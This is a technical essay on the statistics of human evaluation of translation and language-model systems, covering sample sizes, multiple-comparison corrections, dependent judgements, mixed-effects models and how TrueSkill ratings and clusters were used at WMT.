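Most human evaluations are smaller than these calculations require. Card and colleagues looked at papers from a 2019 language processing conference and surveyed the experiments where people rated outputs on a scale. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. In their simulations, three raters and 100 items were too few to detect a difference smaller than about a fifth of the scale when ratings varied as much as they did in most of their data. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, adds that comparing better systems takes larger studies because their outputs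 differ less often. It suggests focusing judgements on inputs where the outputs differ.

Translation evaluations face the same problem when judges rate whole documents, because each rating takes longer and there are fewer of them. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated the power of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which WMT uses on direct assessment scores. For two systems so close that a translation from the better one has a 47% chance of scoring below a translation from the other, the power was 81% with 1,485 translations. With 55 documents it was 8%, so a finding of no difference would have been almost no evidence that the systems were equally good. They recommend at least 385 translations, but at that size the power reaches 80% only if the chance is 44% or less, and it is 30% for the 47% pair.

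### Testing many pairs

Three of WMT's ten contests in 2014 had 13 systems, which make 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about four false differences on average (78 × 0.05 = 3.9). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 98%. Bojar and colleagues ran a sign test on every pair that year, dropping ties, and marked results significant at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels. They describe no correction for the number of tests.

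The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 78 pairs, the p-value threshold falls to 0.00064. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but more than doubles the number of judgements needed for 80% power.

| True share of wins | Untied judgements per pair, one test | Untied judgements per pair, corrected for 78 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 47 |
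| 60% | 194 | 450 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,808 |

WMT's German-to-English contest in 2014 had about 324 judgements per pair, including ties. Even with no ties, that would have been enough to detect only preferences of at least 58% without the correction, or at least 62% with it.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 runs, or 4% with the Bonferroni correction. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but the simulated rate was lower because tests of pairs that share a model tend to produce false differences together.

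Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before Bonferroni correction and three afterwards. All three also remained significant under Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's. One of the three pairs was borderline, as a different but equally defensible statistical model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

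An organiser needs fewer judgements if they test fewer pairs. A team that only wants to compare its own system with the other 12 runs 12 tests instead of 78, and needs about 340 judgements per pair instead of 450 to detect a 60% preference. The team has to choose those pairs before seeing the results, because picking the most promising ones afterwards brings back the false differences that the correction was meant to prevent.

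### When judgements are not independent

The sign test assumes that judgements are independent. Judgements that share a judge, a sentence or a document tend to favour the same system, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

Ranking five outputs gives ten pairwise judgements, but they are not independent. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, the judgement between A and C adds no information. Ten independent judgements with two possible results each could turn out in 1,024 ways, but five outputs can be ranked without ties in only 120 ways.

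Suppose five equally good systems appear in every ranking and there are no ties. In each ranking, system A is equally likely to win 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its four judgements, so its number of wins has a variance of 2. The variance would be 1 if the four judgements were independent coin tosses. So 100 rankings give 400 judgements of A but only as much evidence about A's overall share of wins as 200 independent ones. If A won 224 of the 400, a researcher who treated them as independent would get a p-value of about 0.02, but the p-value is about 0.10 when the test accounts for the dependence between judgements from the same ranking.

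This problem affects any score that pools a system's judgements against several opponents, including Expected Wins and TrueSkill ratings. It doesn't affect a sign test between two systems, because each ranking contains only one judgement of that pair.

Repeated judgements of the same sentences do affect a test between two systems. If each sentence gets *m* judgements, and the correlation between judgements of the same sentence is ρ, the variance is larger than it would be for independent judgements by a factor of

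1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Graham and colleagues found that one well-known evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation had collected 828 judgements per system on only 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, or nine per sentence. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.4, and the 828 judgements are equivalent to about 244 independent ones. They recommend counting only the distinct sentences, here 92, which is correct if the nine judgements always agree and too low otherwise. Using 92 is still safer than using 828, because extra judgements of the same sentences cannot show how the systems would do on other sentences.

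Mandujano Reyes simulated exams whose questions came in groups of 8 to 24 related ones. The true standard error of a model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the estimate that ignored the groups. At 2.1 times, 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 230 independent ones.

Sometimes the effect is negligible. Lee found that more than 99.9% of the questions on Chatbot Arena appeared only once for any pair of models. Accounting for shared questions left the standard errors almost unchanged. That check did not cover people who voted many times, whose votes may also be correlated.

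### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates how much judges and sentences differ and includes this in the uncertainty. For judgements between A and B, a simple version is

*y* = 0.5 + *d* + *u* + *v* + *e*

Here *y* is 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 if the judge prefers B, and *d* is A's overall margin. The particular sentence's effect on the preference for A is *u*, the particular judge's effect is *v*, and *e* is the remaining chance variation. The margin *d* is a fixed effect, a single quantity that the researcher wants to know. The terms *u* and *v* are random effects, so the model treats the sentences and judges as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each varies. The null hypothesis is that *d* is 0. Researchers often model the log-odds of a win in the same way, which keeps the predicted shares between 0 and 1.

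Suppose four judges each compare A and B on the same 50 sentences and prefer A in 120 of the 200 judgements. Suppose also that the judges' leanings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the sentences' of 0.2, so that their variances are 0.01 and 0.04. That leaves about 0.20 of the total variance of 0.25 for chance. The variance of the estimated margin is then

0.01/4 + 0.04/50 + 0.20/200 = 0.0043

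The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.066, compared with 0.035 if the judgements were independent. The 200 judgements give about as much precision as 58 independent ones. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.006, and the mixed-effects calculation gives about 0.13.

The first term is the largest because there are only four judges. Adding 200 judgements by having the same four judge another 50 sentences would reduce the standard error only to 0.058. Adding 200 by having four new judges compare the outputs for the original 50 sentences would reduce it to 0.050.

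Researchers use similar models when people give scores instead of preferences. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared answers to questions about diabetes, with three raters scoring each answer. Its statistical model had a random effect for each rater and each patient case, to account for harsh raters and difficult cases. But a harsh rater lowers the scores of both sides, so the harshness largely cancels out of the comparison. A rater who likes the language model's style is a bigger problem, and accounting for that requires another random effect, for how much each rater's scores depend on who wrote the answer. Card and colleagues included this kind of effect for both raters and items in their simulations.

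Leaving out a random effect can also make a comparison less precise. Mandujano Reyes fitted a statistical model that allowed for the subject of each exam question but not for the question itself. Some questions are harder than others for every model, and treating that as chance gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding the question reduced it to 0.0130. When groups differ only weakly, software can also estimate the variation between them as zero, and the model then assumes independence. This happened in an early version of Mandujano Reyes's simulations. A study with three or four judges runs a similar risk, because so few people give little information about how much judges differ in general.

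### Resampling has the same weakness

TrueSkill users often estimate uncertainty by resampling, but whether this avoids this problem depends on how they resample. In 2014, WMT drew a random sample of its pairwise judgements, with repeats allowed and the same size as the original set, and computed TrueSkill ratings from it. It did this 1,000 times and recorded the range of ranks that each system took. Drawing judgements one at a time treats the ten judgements from each ranking as independent. In the example of five equal systems, this would make the standard error of a system's overall share of wins about 30% too small. The rank ranges would be too narrow, and some systems would look distinguishable when they are not.

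The remedy is to resample whole rankings, or to keep all the judgements from one judge or one document together when resampling. An organiser with many rankings but few judges should resample the judges, because a different set of judges could change the result most.

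## Why TrueSkill can rank with fewer judgements

Sign tests require enough judgements for every pair of systems. TrueSkill can work with fewer because it combines a system's judgements against all opponents into one rating, changes uncertain ratings the most, and lets organisers use the ratings to choose which pair to compare next. These advantages overlap, and other methods share some of them.

### Evidence from every opponent

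If judges usually prefer A to C and rarely prefer B to C, then A is probably better than B, even if nobody has compared the two. A method that estimates each pair separately cannot use this indirect evidence. Hopkins and May (2013) include such a method among their baselines in *Models of Translation Competitions* and point out that it infers nothing about A against C, even if A is much better than B and B is much better than C.

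The value of indirect evidence grows with the number of systems. Suppose *k* systems are nearly equal in quality and every pair has *n* independent judgements. The estimated gap between two systems' Bradley-Terry strengths has a variance of 4/*n* using only their direct judgements and 8/(*kn*) using all the judgements. The full set is therefore as informative as *k*/2 times as many direct judgements, which is 2.5 times for 5 systems and 6.5 times for 13. WMT's judgements were not independent because they came from five-way rankings, which halves the benefit for equal systems, to about 3.25 times for 13.

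Needing fewer judgements matters most when each one is expensive. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) used TrueSkill to rate 17 players of the video game Minecraft. Thirteen were the leading programs from BASALT, a contest with tasks that are hard to score automatically, such as building a house in the style of a village. The others were two people, a simple program trained to imitate people, and a program that acted at random. Paid workers watched videos of two players attempting the same task and chose the better one. The 3,049 judgements took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each.

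The judgements, if spread evenly over 136 pairs and four tasks, come to between five and six per pair on each task. A sign test on so few is nearly useless, since even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.06. But each player took part in about 360 judgements overall. On a normalised scale, TrueSkill rated the two people at 2.43 and 2.17, the best program at 0.73 and the random program at −1.35. Gaps that wide are the easiest to find, so the contest shows less about how well TrueSkill separates players of similar skill.

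Indirect evidence helps only if a single number describes each system's quality. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, comparisons with C wrongly favour B over A, and collecting more of them makes the mistake look more certain. Bradley-Terry and Expected Wins use the same indirect evidence, so the saving is not unique to TrueSkill. When every pair has the same number of judgements and the systems are nearly equal, Expected Wins detects a small gap between two of them as precisely as Bradley-Terry does.

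### Uncertain systems learn fastest

TrueSkill changes a system's rating more when that rating is uncertain, so it needs fewer judgements than Elo with a fixed K. The larger changes add no evidence, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the whole set of judgements also gives each one its proper weight, but TrueSkill has the advantage of doing so one judgement at a time. *GitRanking* reports that placing a new software topic takes about 15 comparisons, close to Microsoft's minimum of 12 for one-against-one games.

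### Choosing the next pair

An organiser who has to fix the pairs in advance will spend many judgements confirming that the best system beats the worst. TrueSkill's ratings offer a way to avoid this. Herbrich and colleagues define match quality, a score that Xbox Live uses to pair players:

*q* = √(2β² / *c*²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2*c*²)), where *c*² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The first factor falls as the uncertainty about the two skills grows. The second factor is 1 when the two means are equal and falls as they move apart. For a very small draw margin, their product, the match quality, is the chance of a draw divided by the highest chance of a draw that any pair could have. The documentation of the Python library TrueSkill mistakenly describes it as the chance of a draw itself. Two newcomers on the Xbox scale have a match quality of 0.45, but with the usual draw margin they draw about 4.5% of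 the time.

Herbrich and colleagues remark that the most evenly matched pairing is also the most informative, because its result is the hardest to predict. This holds when the candidate pairs are equally uncertain. Otherwise, match quality can favour a less informative pair.

| Pair (Xbox scale) | Gap in μ | σ of each | Match quality | σ after the favourite, or either equal, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
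| Two newcomers | 0 | 8.33 | 0.45 | 7.19 |
| Two established equals | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.991 |
| Two established systems far apart | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The two established equals have the best match quality, but a judgement between them reduces σ by less than 1%, while a judgement between the newcomers reduces it by 14%. An organiser who always chose the pair with the highest match quality would keep comparing systems whose ratings were already precise. A better rule also uses σ. *GitRanking* used one such rule, ASAP, which estimates how much each possible comparison would reduce the uncertainty in the ratings.

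Choosing which pairs to judge helps more when the systems differ widely. Under TrueSkill's assumptions, a judgement on a pair that the better system wins 90% of the time gives about half as much information about the gap in skill as a judgement on an evenly matched pair. At 99%, it gives about a ninth. Skipping lopsided pairs therefore saves many judgements when a few systems are very weak.

When systems are nearly equal, concentrating judgements on neighbours in the ranking saves almost no judgements beyond what indirect evidence already saves. Suppose an organiser has 13 such systems and spends the whole budget on the 12 pairs of neighbours instead of all 78 pairs. Each pair of neighbours gets 6.5 times as many direct judgements but loses the useful evidence from other opponents, which was worth the same factor, so the precision is the same. The organiser does gain if they plan to run sign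 tests on the neighbours, because a sign test ignores indirect evidence.

### How low the number could go

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill's speed with a theoretical limit. Ranking *n* players takes about *n* log *n* bits of information, and they assumed each eight-player game provides log 8 bits per player. The limit is therefore log(*n*)/log(8) games per player. They put it at about five, the value for roughly 33,000 players. The two top players in their plot needed about ten games.

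An exact count puts the limit at about seven games for the same number of players, rather than five. Eight players can finish in 40,320 orders, so the result of a game carries at most 15.3 bits, while the estimate of five assumes 24. The two players are therefore closer to the limit than the paper suggests, although the limit assumes that the better player always wins.

The same calculation for translation systems shows how much noise increases the number of judgements needed. Thirteen systems can be ranked in about 6.2 billion orders, so finding the right order takes at least 33 comparisons with two possible results each. Merge insertion, a sorting method, never needs more than 34. In 2013, WMT used about 80,000 judgements to rank 13 French-to-English systems, more than 2,000 times as many.

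Nearly all of that difference arises because judges disagree and the relative quality of systems varies between sentences. If judges prefer the better of two systems 55% of the time, one judgement provides about 0.007 bits of information, about 1/140 as much as a comparison that is always right. A rating method can choose useful pairs to judge and combine the judgements well, but it cannot make each judgement less noisy.

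Microsoft aimed to minimise the number of games, but the 2006 paper does not prove that TrueSkill reaches the minimum. There is reason to think it does not, because TrueSkill discards the links between ratings, and a method that kept them would waste less evidence. Some other methods for choosing pairs also limit the chance of a wrong ranking, which TrueSkill does not.

### The experiment on WMT's stored judgements

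Sakaguchi and colleagues tested whether TrueSkill could reduce the work of judging translations. They trained three models on between 400 and 6,400 of WMT's 2013 judgements, which covered ten language pairs. One series of training sets contained only researchers' judgements, and the other also included paid workers' judgements. They used another 2,000 researcher judgements for tuning and 2,000 more for testing.

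Each model had to predict whether a judge had preferred the first system, preferred the second or called a tie. Its input identified the two systems but not the sentence, so it made the same prediction every time that pair came up. Its accuracy could therefore be at most 52.5%, which it would reach by predicting the most common verdict for every pair. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

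The two alternatives to TrueSkill were Expected Wins and a model by Hopkins and May. Hopkins and May had complained that WMT's 2012 results contained five different rankings for English to German with no guidance on which to trust. They proposed choosing between rankings by testing how well each model predicted judgements that had not been used to fit it. In their model, each system has an average quality, each translation's quality varies around that average, and a judge sees that quality with some random error. If two translations look closer in quality than a fixed distance, the judge calls a tie.

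These assumptions are nearly the same as TrueSkill's, and the fixed distance serves the same purpose as the draw margin. The main difference is that fitting the Hopkins-May model takes repeated passes through all the judgements until the averages stop changing much, so the order of the judgements does not matter. The model also gives every system the same variance, whereas TrueSkill stores a separate σ for each.

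Hopkins and May published no code, so Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote their own version. It moves the two translations' qualities just far enough to agree with each verdict, whereas a standard fit would draw them at random from all the values that agree. Its results may therefore differ from the original's.

For TrueSkill they started every system at μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, with a draw margin of 0.25 and no drift. To choose a pair, the program takes one system, for example the one with the largest σ. It then picks an opponent at random, with a probability proportional to

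exp(−|μ₁ − μ₂|)

An opponent with the same μ has a weight of 1, an opponent 1 point away has 0.37 and an opponent 2 points away has 0.14. With only these three opponents, the system would meet them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This rule replaced match quality, which was close to 1 for almost every pair under the chosen settings.

For French to English, the pairs that TrueSkill selected in the first fifth of the run were spread about evenly over all the systems. In the last fifth, most were between neighbours in the ranking. This selection has less effect when the systems are close together. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) lists TrueSkill scores from 0.359 to −0.501 for 16 English-to-German systems. With those scores, the top system would be compared with the second-ranked system in 9% of its comparisons and with the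 weakest in 4%. If opponents were chosen at random, each would appear in 6.7%.

TrueSkill predicted the test judgements best at every size of training set, but by small margins.

| Training judgements | Expected Wins | Hopkins-May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, researchers and paid workers | 46.5% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| 6,400, researchers and paid workers | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 400, researchers only | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
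| 6,400, researchers only | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

TrueSkill compares most favourably when we look at how many judgements each method needed for the same accuracy. On the mixed data, TrueSkill with 400 judgements matched Expected Wins with 1,600, and TrueSkill with 1,600 beat Expected Wins with 6,400. On the researchers' judgements, TrueSkill needed about half as many, reaching 49.3% accuracy with 1,600 while Expected Wins reached 49.2% with 3,200.

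TrueSkill's advantage almost disappeared once there was plenty of good data. With 6,400 researcher judgements, it led Expected Wins by 0.2 points, or 4 judgements in 2,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues do not report a significance test for any of these differences.

TrueSkill also did no better than the Hopkins-May model on perplexity, the measure that Hopkins and May had proposed. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely verdicts that a model leaves open, so pure guessing gives 3 and lower is better. The two models scored about the same on the mixed data, and Hopkins-May did better on the researchers' judgements. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that accuracy matters more, but a model's probabilities are also worth testing if it uses them to decide which systems differ.

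They also tried treating each ranking as one game with up to five players. With 400 games, accuracy rose from 47.9% for two players to 49.2% for five, because a five-way ranking contains ten pairwise judgements. When they instead held the number of pairwise judgements at 400, accuracy fell to 45.9% for five players, because the judgements came from only 40 rankings. The difference had disappeared by 6,400 judgements.

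The largest claimed saving in judgements was in separating systems into clusters, groups that the ranking cannot tell apart. For French to English, TrueSkill split the 13 systems into more clusters than its rivals did from the same number of judgements. It also ranked the systems in the same order after 1,000 judgements as after 25,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues compare the 25,000 judgements with the 80,000 used for WMT's official result, but that result had eight clusters, and their plot for TrueSkill goes no higher than seven. More clusters are also an advantage only if the divisions between them are real.

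### What the experiment compared

TrueSkill selected its own training judgements, while Expected Wins and Hopkins-May learned from judgements drawn at random. The experiment therefore changed both the model and the choice of pairs, and cannot show how much each contributed. Running TrueSkill on random pairs, and Expected Wins on the pairs TrueSkill had selected, would have separated the two effects.

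The experiment was also a simulation. When TrueSkill requested a pair, the program drew a stored judgement of that pair, and it could draw the same one more than once. It didn't have to find judges, and it updated every rating before the next request. In a real evaluation, dozens of people judge at the same time, so the program has to choose pairs before it has the results of judgements still in progress.

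Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2016) explain in *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* that the WMT organisers tested the same three models on equal data in 2014, measuring how well each predicted held-out judgements, and adopted TrueSkill, which scored highest. Averaged over ten language pairs, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 48.1% for Hopkins-May and 48.0% for Expected Wins, with a ceiling of 49.2%. The three models also ranked the systems almost identically. The organisers preferred TrueSkill mainly because its rankings varied less from one randomised run to another, which let them report more clusters from the same data.

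Most of TrueSkill's advantage in the 2013 simulation may have come from the choice of pairs, or from the small training sets, where Expected Wins is weakest. With 13 systems, 400 judgements give about five per pair, and Expected Wins weights each pair's win rate equally, however unreliable it is.

### What the noise setting does to the ratings

To reduce order dependence, Sakaguchi and colleagues set the drift to zero and made the performance noise depend on the amount of data:

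β = 0.025 × (number of judgements) × σ²

With σ = 0.5, the printed formula makes β 0.00625 times the number of judgements, which is 2.5 for 400 judgements and about 156 for 25,000. On Xbox Live, β is half the starting σ, which would be 0.25 here. The table shows the consequences for 13 systems without ties. Its last column shows how much further a win moves a new system's rating when the opponent is 1 point stronger than when it is 1 point weaker.

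| Setting | β | Rise in μ from a first win | σ at the end | Stronger opponent compared with weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox ratio | 0.25 | – | – | 6.5 times |
| 400 judgements | 2.5 | 0.058 | 0.37 | 1.54 times |
| 1,600 judgements | 10 | 0.014 | 0.46 | 1.12 times |
| 6,400 judgements | 40 | 0.0035 | 0.49 | 1.03 times |
| 25,000 judgements | 156 | 0.0009 | 0.50 | 1.01 times |

When β is very large, the model gives each system a nearly even chance of winning any comparison. Each win then raises μ by almost the same amount and each loss lowers it by about that much, whoever the opponent was, and a tie changes almost nothing. The order of the judgements stops mattering, as Sakaguchi and colleagues intended, but μ becomes nearly proportional to wins minus losses, so TrueSkill does little more than count them.

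After 25,000 judgements the uncertainty σ is still 0.497, almost the same as at the start, so it no longer shows how much evidence a rating rests on. The system with the largest σ is still the one with the fewest judgements, though, so choosing that system next keeps the number of judgements per system even.

With the printed β, TrueSkill also ignores the strength of the opponents. In the earlier example, judges preferred A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 360 of 400. With a hundred times as many judgements in the same proportions, A would have 2,000 more wins than losses, and B would have 30,000 more. TrueSkill would then rate B at about 13 and A at about 0.9, although judges preferred A when they compared the two directly. Expected Wins made the same mistake, whereas Bradley-Terry puts A first.

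WMT largely avoided the problem because it selected systems for each ranking at random, so each system was compared with every other about equally often. If all systems also have the same number of judgements, wins minus losses is a reasonable score, because it ranks them in the same order as their share of wins, with each tie counted as half a win. When the numbers differ, a system with 600 wins and 400 losses scores 200, while a system with 70 wins and 30 losses scores only 40 despite winning a larger share.

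Choosing pairs adaptively removes this protection. If strong systems mostly meet other strong systems, they win only about half of their judgements, so a count of wins minus losses places them too close to the middle. The exp(−|gap|) rule favours close pairs only mildly, which limits this error, but a rule that concentrated harder on close pairs would need a model that gives more credit for beating strong opponents. The large β and the choice of close pairs therefore work against each other.

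Sakaguchi and colleagues remark that match quality was close to 1 for most pairs. This fits the printed formula, which gives 0.9998 for two systems 1 point apart at 6,400 judgements. If the last factor in the formula should be σ instead of σ², β doubles and the effects are stronger. The paper's curves for the effect of surprising results on the ratings use a total uncertainty of *c* = 0.8, about what the Xbox ratio would give. But under the printed setting, *c* is already 3.6 at 400 judgements and reaches 221 at 25,000, where surprise has almost no effect.

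### Whether anyone used adaptive choice live

The code for Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme's paper, *TrueSkill for WMT*, includes an optional script that proposes the next systems to compare. WMT's accounts of its evaluations give no sign that it used the script while judges were working. In 2014 the organisers described steering judges towards evenly matched systems as an unexplored idea, and in 2015 they still drew the systems for each ranking at random.

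WMT published its 2016 judgements with instructions for reproducing the ranking, which run TrueSkill 1,000 times for each language pair on judgements already collected. Average direct-assessment scores replaced TrueSkill in the official results from 2017, as Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics* records. WMT thus used TrueSkill for three years without using the feature expected to save the most judgements.

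The number of judgements does not show a saving either.

| Year | Method for the official ranking | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Share of wins and ties | 63,045 |
| 2012 | Expected Wins | 101,969 |
| 2013 | Expected Wins | 942,840 |
| 2014 | TrueSkill | 328,830 |
| 2015 | TrueSkill | 542,732 |

Bojar and colleagues credit TrueSkill with making it possible to rely on researchers alone in 2014. The total number of judgements fell by about two thirds that year because WMT published its rankings without judgements from paid workers, who had supplied about two thirds of the 2013 total. Researchers made slightly more judgements in 2014 than the roughly 314,000 they had made in 2013. The 2015 figure includes verdicts that WMT copied between systems with nearly identical translations, and the judges completed 29,007 rankings that year, compared with about 32,900 in 2014.

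*GitRanking* used ASAP to choose pairs of software topics, and its annotators judged which topic in each pair was more general. ASAP works from TrueSkill's ratings but selects comparisons by how much information they are expected to add. Comparing every pair was impractical, since even one judgement per pair would have meant 45,150 judgements for the 301 topics.

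## How a TrueSkill ranking declares one system better

A table sorted by μ always has a system in first place, even when the top two ratings are almost identical. An organiser needs a further rule to claim that the first system is better than the second. From the ratings alone, the organiser can check whether the two systems' likely ranges of skill overlap, compare their cautious scores, or calculate the probability that one skill exceeds the other. WMT instead reran the ranking on resampled judgements and grouped systems whose ranks overlapped.

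### Three rules for one pair

Suppose system A has μ = 27 and system B has μ = 25 on the Xbox scale, where the performance noise β is 4.17, and both have σ = 0.6. With no drift, reaching that σ takes about 150 judgements per system.

According to the documentation of the Python library TrueSkill, a player's real skill lies within μ ± 2σ with 95% confidence. A's interval is 25.8 to 28.2 and B's is 23.8 to 26.2. The intervals overlap, so an organiser who requires them to be separate would report no difference.

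Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is too strict. B is the better system only if the errors in the two estimates add up to more than 2 points in A's favour. Errors in two separate estimates partly cancel on average, so the standard deviation of the gap is √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85, not 1.2. The intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.4, and at that point the probability that A is better is already 99.8%. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) warn that ranks worked out from each system's own interval are generally unreliable, and they recommend calculating intervals for the gaps between systems.

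Xbox leaderboards display the cautious score, μ − 3σ. A scores 25.2 and B scores 23.2, so A ranks first. Herbrich and colleagues chose this score so that only players who are almost certainly highly skilled reach the top. They call it the 1% lower quantile, but only about 0.13% of a normal distribution lies below it, and the 1% point is μ − 2.33σ.

Sorting by the cautious score puts one system first, however small the difference. Having few judgements also lowers a system's score. If A's σ were 1.5, its score would be 22.5 and it would drop below B, even though, according to the ratings, A would still have an 89% chance of being the better system.

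The probability rule answers the organiser's question most directly. If the two beliefs are independent, the probability that A's skill exceeds B's is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

which is Φ(2 / 0.85), or about 99%. The organiser still has to choose a threshold, such as 95% or 97.5%.

Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* describes Bayeselo, a free tool for chess programmers that estimates ratings from game records and prints a table of the "likelihood of superiority" for each pair. In one example, the program Dragon is rated 118 points above Zarkov, after 8 games for Dragon and 9 for Zarkov. Their rating intervals overlap widely, and the likelihood that Dragon is better is 85%. Dragon is also rated 60 points above Cerebro, which had played only 4 games, and the likelihood that Dragon is better than Cerebro is 59%.

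### Confidence and the size of the difference

The 99% in the example is the confidence that A is better at all. How often judges will prefer A is a separate calculation, because each judgement adds its own noise:

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

This gives Φ(2 / 5.95), or about 63%. More judgements would push the first figure towards 100%, but the second would stay near 63% if the gap in μ did not change. The same distinction applies to Dragon and Zarkov, where Dragon's 118-point rating lead means it should score about two thirds of the points in their games.

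| Gap in μ | σ of each | μ ± 2σ intervals | Probability that A is better | A's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | overlap | 83% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.6 | overlap | 99% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.4 | separate | 99.98% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | overlap | 99% | 51% |
| 8 | 4 | overlap | 92% | 84% |

The last two rows show how much the two figures can differ. With a gap of 0.2, the organiser can be nearly sure that A is better, but judges would hardly notice the difference, and that certainty takes about 15,000 judgements per system. With a gap of 8 and few judgements, A is probably much better, but there is an 8% chance that it is worse. A reader choosing between the systems needs both figures.

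### The correlation that TrueSkill drops

The probability formula treats the beliefs about A's and B's skills as independent. But a judgement between A and B makes those beliefs correlated, and TrueSkill doesn't keep the correlation because it stores a separate rating for each system.

After the first judgement between two new systems, σ is 7.19 for each. If the two skills are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(51.8 + 51.8) = 10.2, which gives A an 80% chance of being better. The exact calculation also subtracts twice the covariance, a measure of how far the two skills vary together. Twice the covariance is 35.4 here, so the standard deviation falls to √(51.8 + 51.8 − 35.4) = 8.3 and A's chance of being better rises to 85%.

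TrueSkill loses the covariance between two players' skills when it updates their ratings. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes the procedure that most such methods share. They combine separate beliefs about the two players with the result to get a joint belief about the pair, then split it into two separate beliefs that keep each player's mean and spread but not the covariance.

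TrueSkill leaves out the covariances between players' skills because a large player base has too many pairs to track. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) describes the fuller version, which represents beliefs about all the skills as a bell curve with a mean for each player and a matrix of covariances. Xbox Live had more than 2 million subscribers in 2005, which makes about 2 trillion pairs. A contest between 13 translation systems has 78, so an organiser could easily keep all the covariances.

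In *Whole-History Rating*, Coulom calls the missing covariance a weakness of Glicko and TrueSkill. Suppose two newcomers play many games against each other and none against anyone else, so that the gap between their skills is well estimated. If one then plays established opponents and its rating rises, the other's should rise too, but TrueSkill leaves it unchanged.

Coulom tested several methods on 2.3 million games from an online server for the board game Go. His own method, which refits each player's whole history, predicted the winner in 55.79% of games, compared with 55.54% for TrueSkill. The gain is small but larger than chance would explain.

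The effect on a verdict depends mostly on the number of systems. If *k* nearly equal systems have all been compared with each other many times and there is no drift, the variance of a gap calculated from the two σ values is too large by a factor of *k*/(*k* − 1). If A and B in the example were the only two systems, the variance would be double the exact one. The true standard deviation of the gap would be 0.6 instead of 0.85, and the probability that A is better would be above 99.9%. With 13 systems, the standard deviation is only 4% too large.

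Treating judgements from five-way rankings as independent is an error in the other direction, and it can matter more. The variance of the gap between nearly equal systems is then about twice what it appears to be. For A and B in a contest of 13 systems, correcting both errors lowers the probability from 99% to about 96%.

### Rank ranges and clusters

None of these three rules would have suited WMT. Under the settings Sakaguchi and colleagues published for translation, σ stays close to its starting value of 0.5 no matter how many judgements are collected. In WMT's 2014 English-to-German contest, the best system scored 0.264 and the worst −0.325. With σ at 0.5, their intervals mostly overlap. Even after more than 54,000 judgements, the probability rule gives the best system only an 80% chance of being better than the worst.

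WMT used a rule that ignores σ and needs only the order of the systems. Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, proposed it for rankings by Expected Wins, and WMT applied it to TrueSkill from 2014 to 2016:

1. Resample the judgements 1,000 times, run TrueSkill on each sample from the starting values, and record each system's rank by μ. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the judgements and repeats others.
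2. For each system, put its 1,000 ranks in order and discard the best 25 and the worst 25. The best and worst ranks that remain are its rank range.
3. Divide the ranking wherever no system's range extends across the line. The systems between two dividing lines form a cluster.

Sakaguchi and colleagues ran TrueSkill 100 times and discarded each system's best two and worst two ranks to get its rank range. Running it 1,000 times divided the systems just as finely. If the program processes each sample in the order it drew the judgements, the rank ranges also include variation caused by that order.

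Suppose four systems finish 1,000 runs as follows:

| System | Runs in 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 963 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 1–2 |
| B | 20 | 569 | 407 | 4 | 2–3 |
| C | 17 | 397 | 578 | 8 | 2–3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 12 | 988 | 4 |

Dropping A's worst 25 ranks removes its 3 third places and 22 of its second places. That leaves 12 second places, so its range is 1–2. Dropping D's best 25 ranks removes all 12 of its third places, so its range is fourth place only. A's range overlaps those of B and C at second place, and no range overlaps D's. The published result therefore has two clusters, with A, B and C in the first and D in the second.

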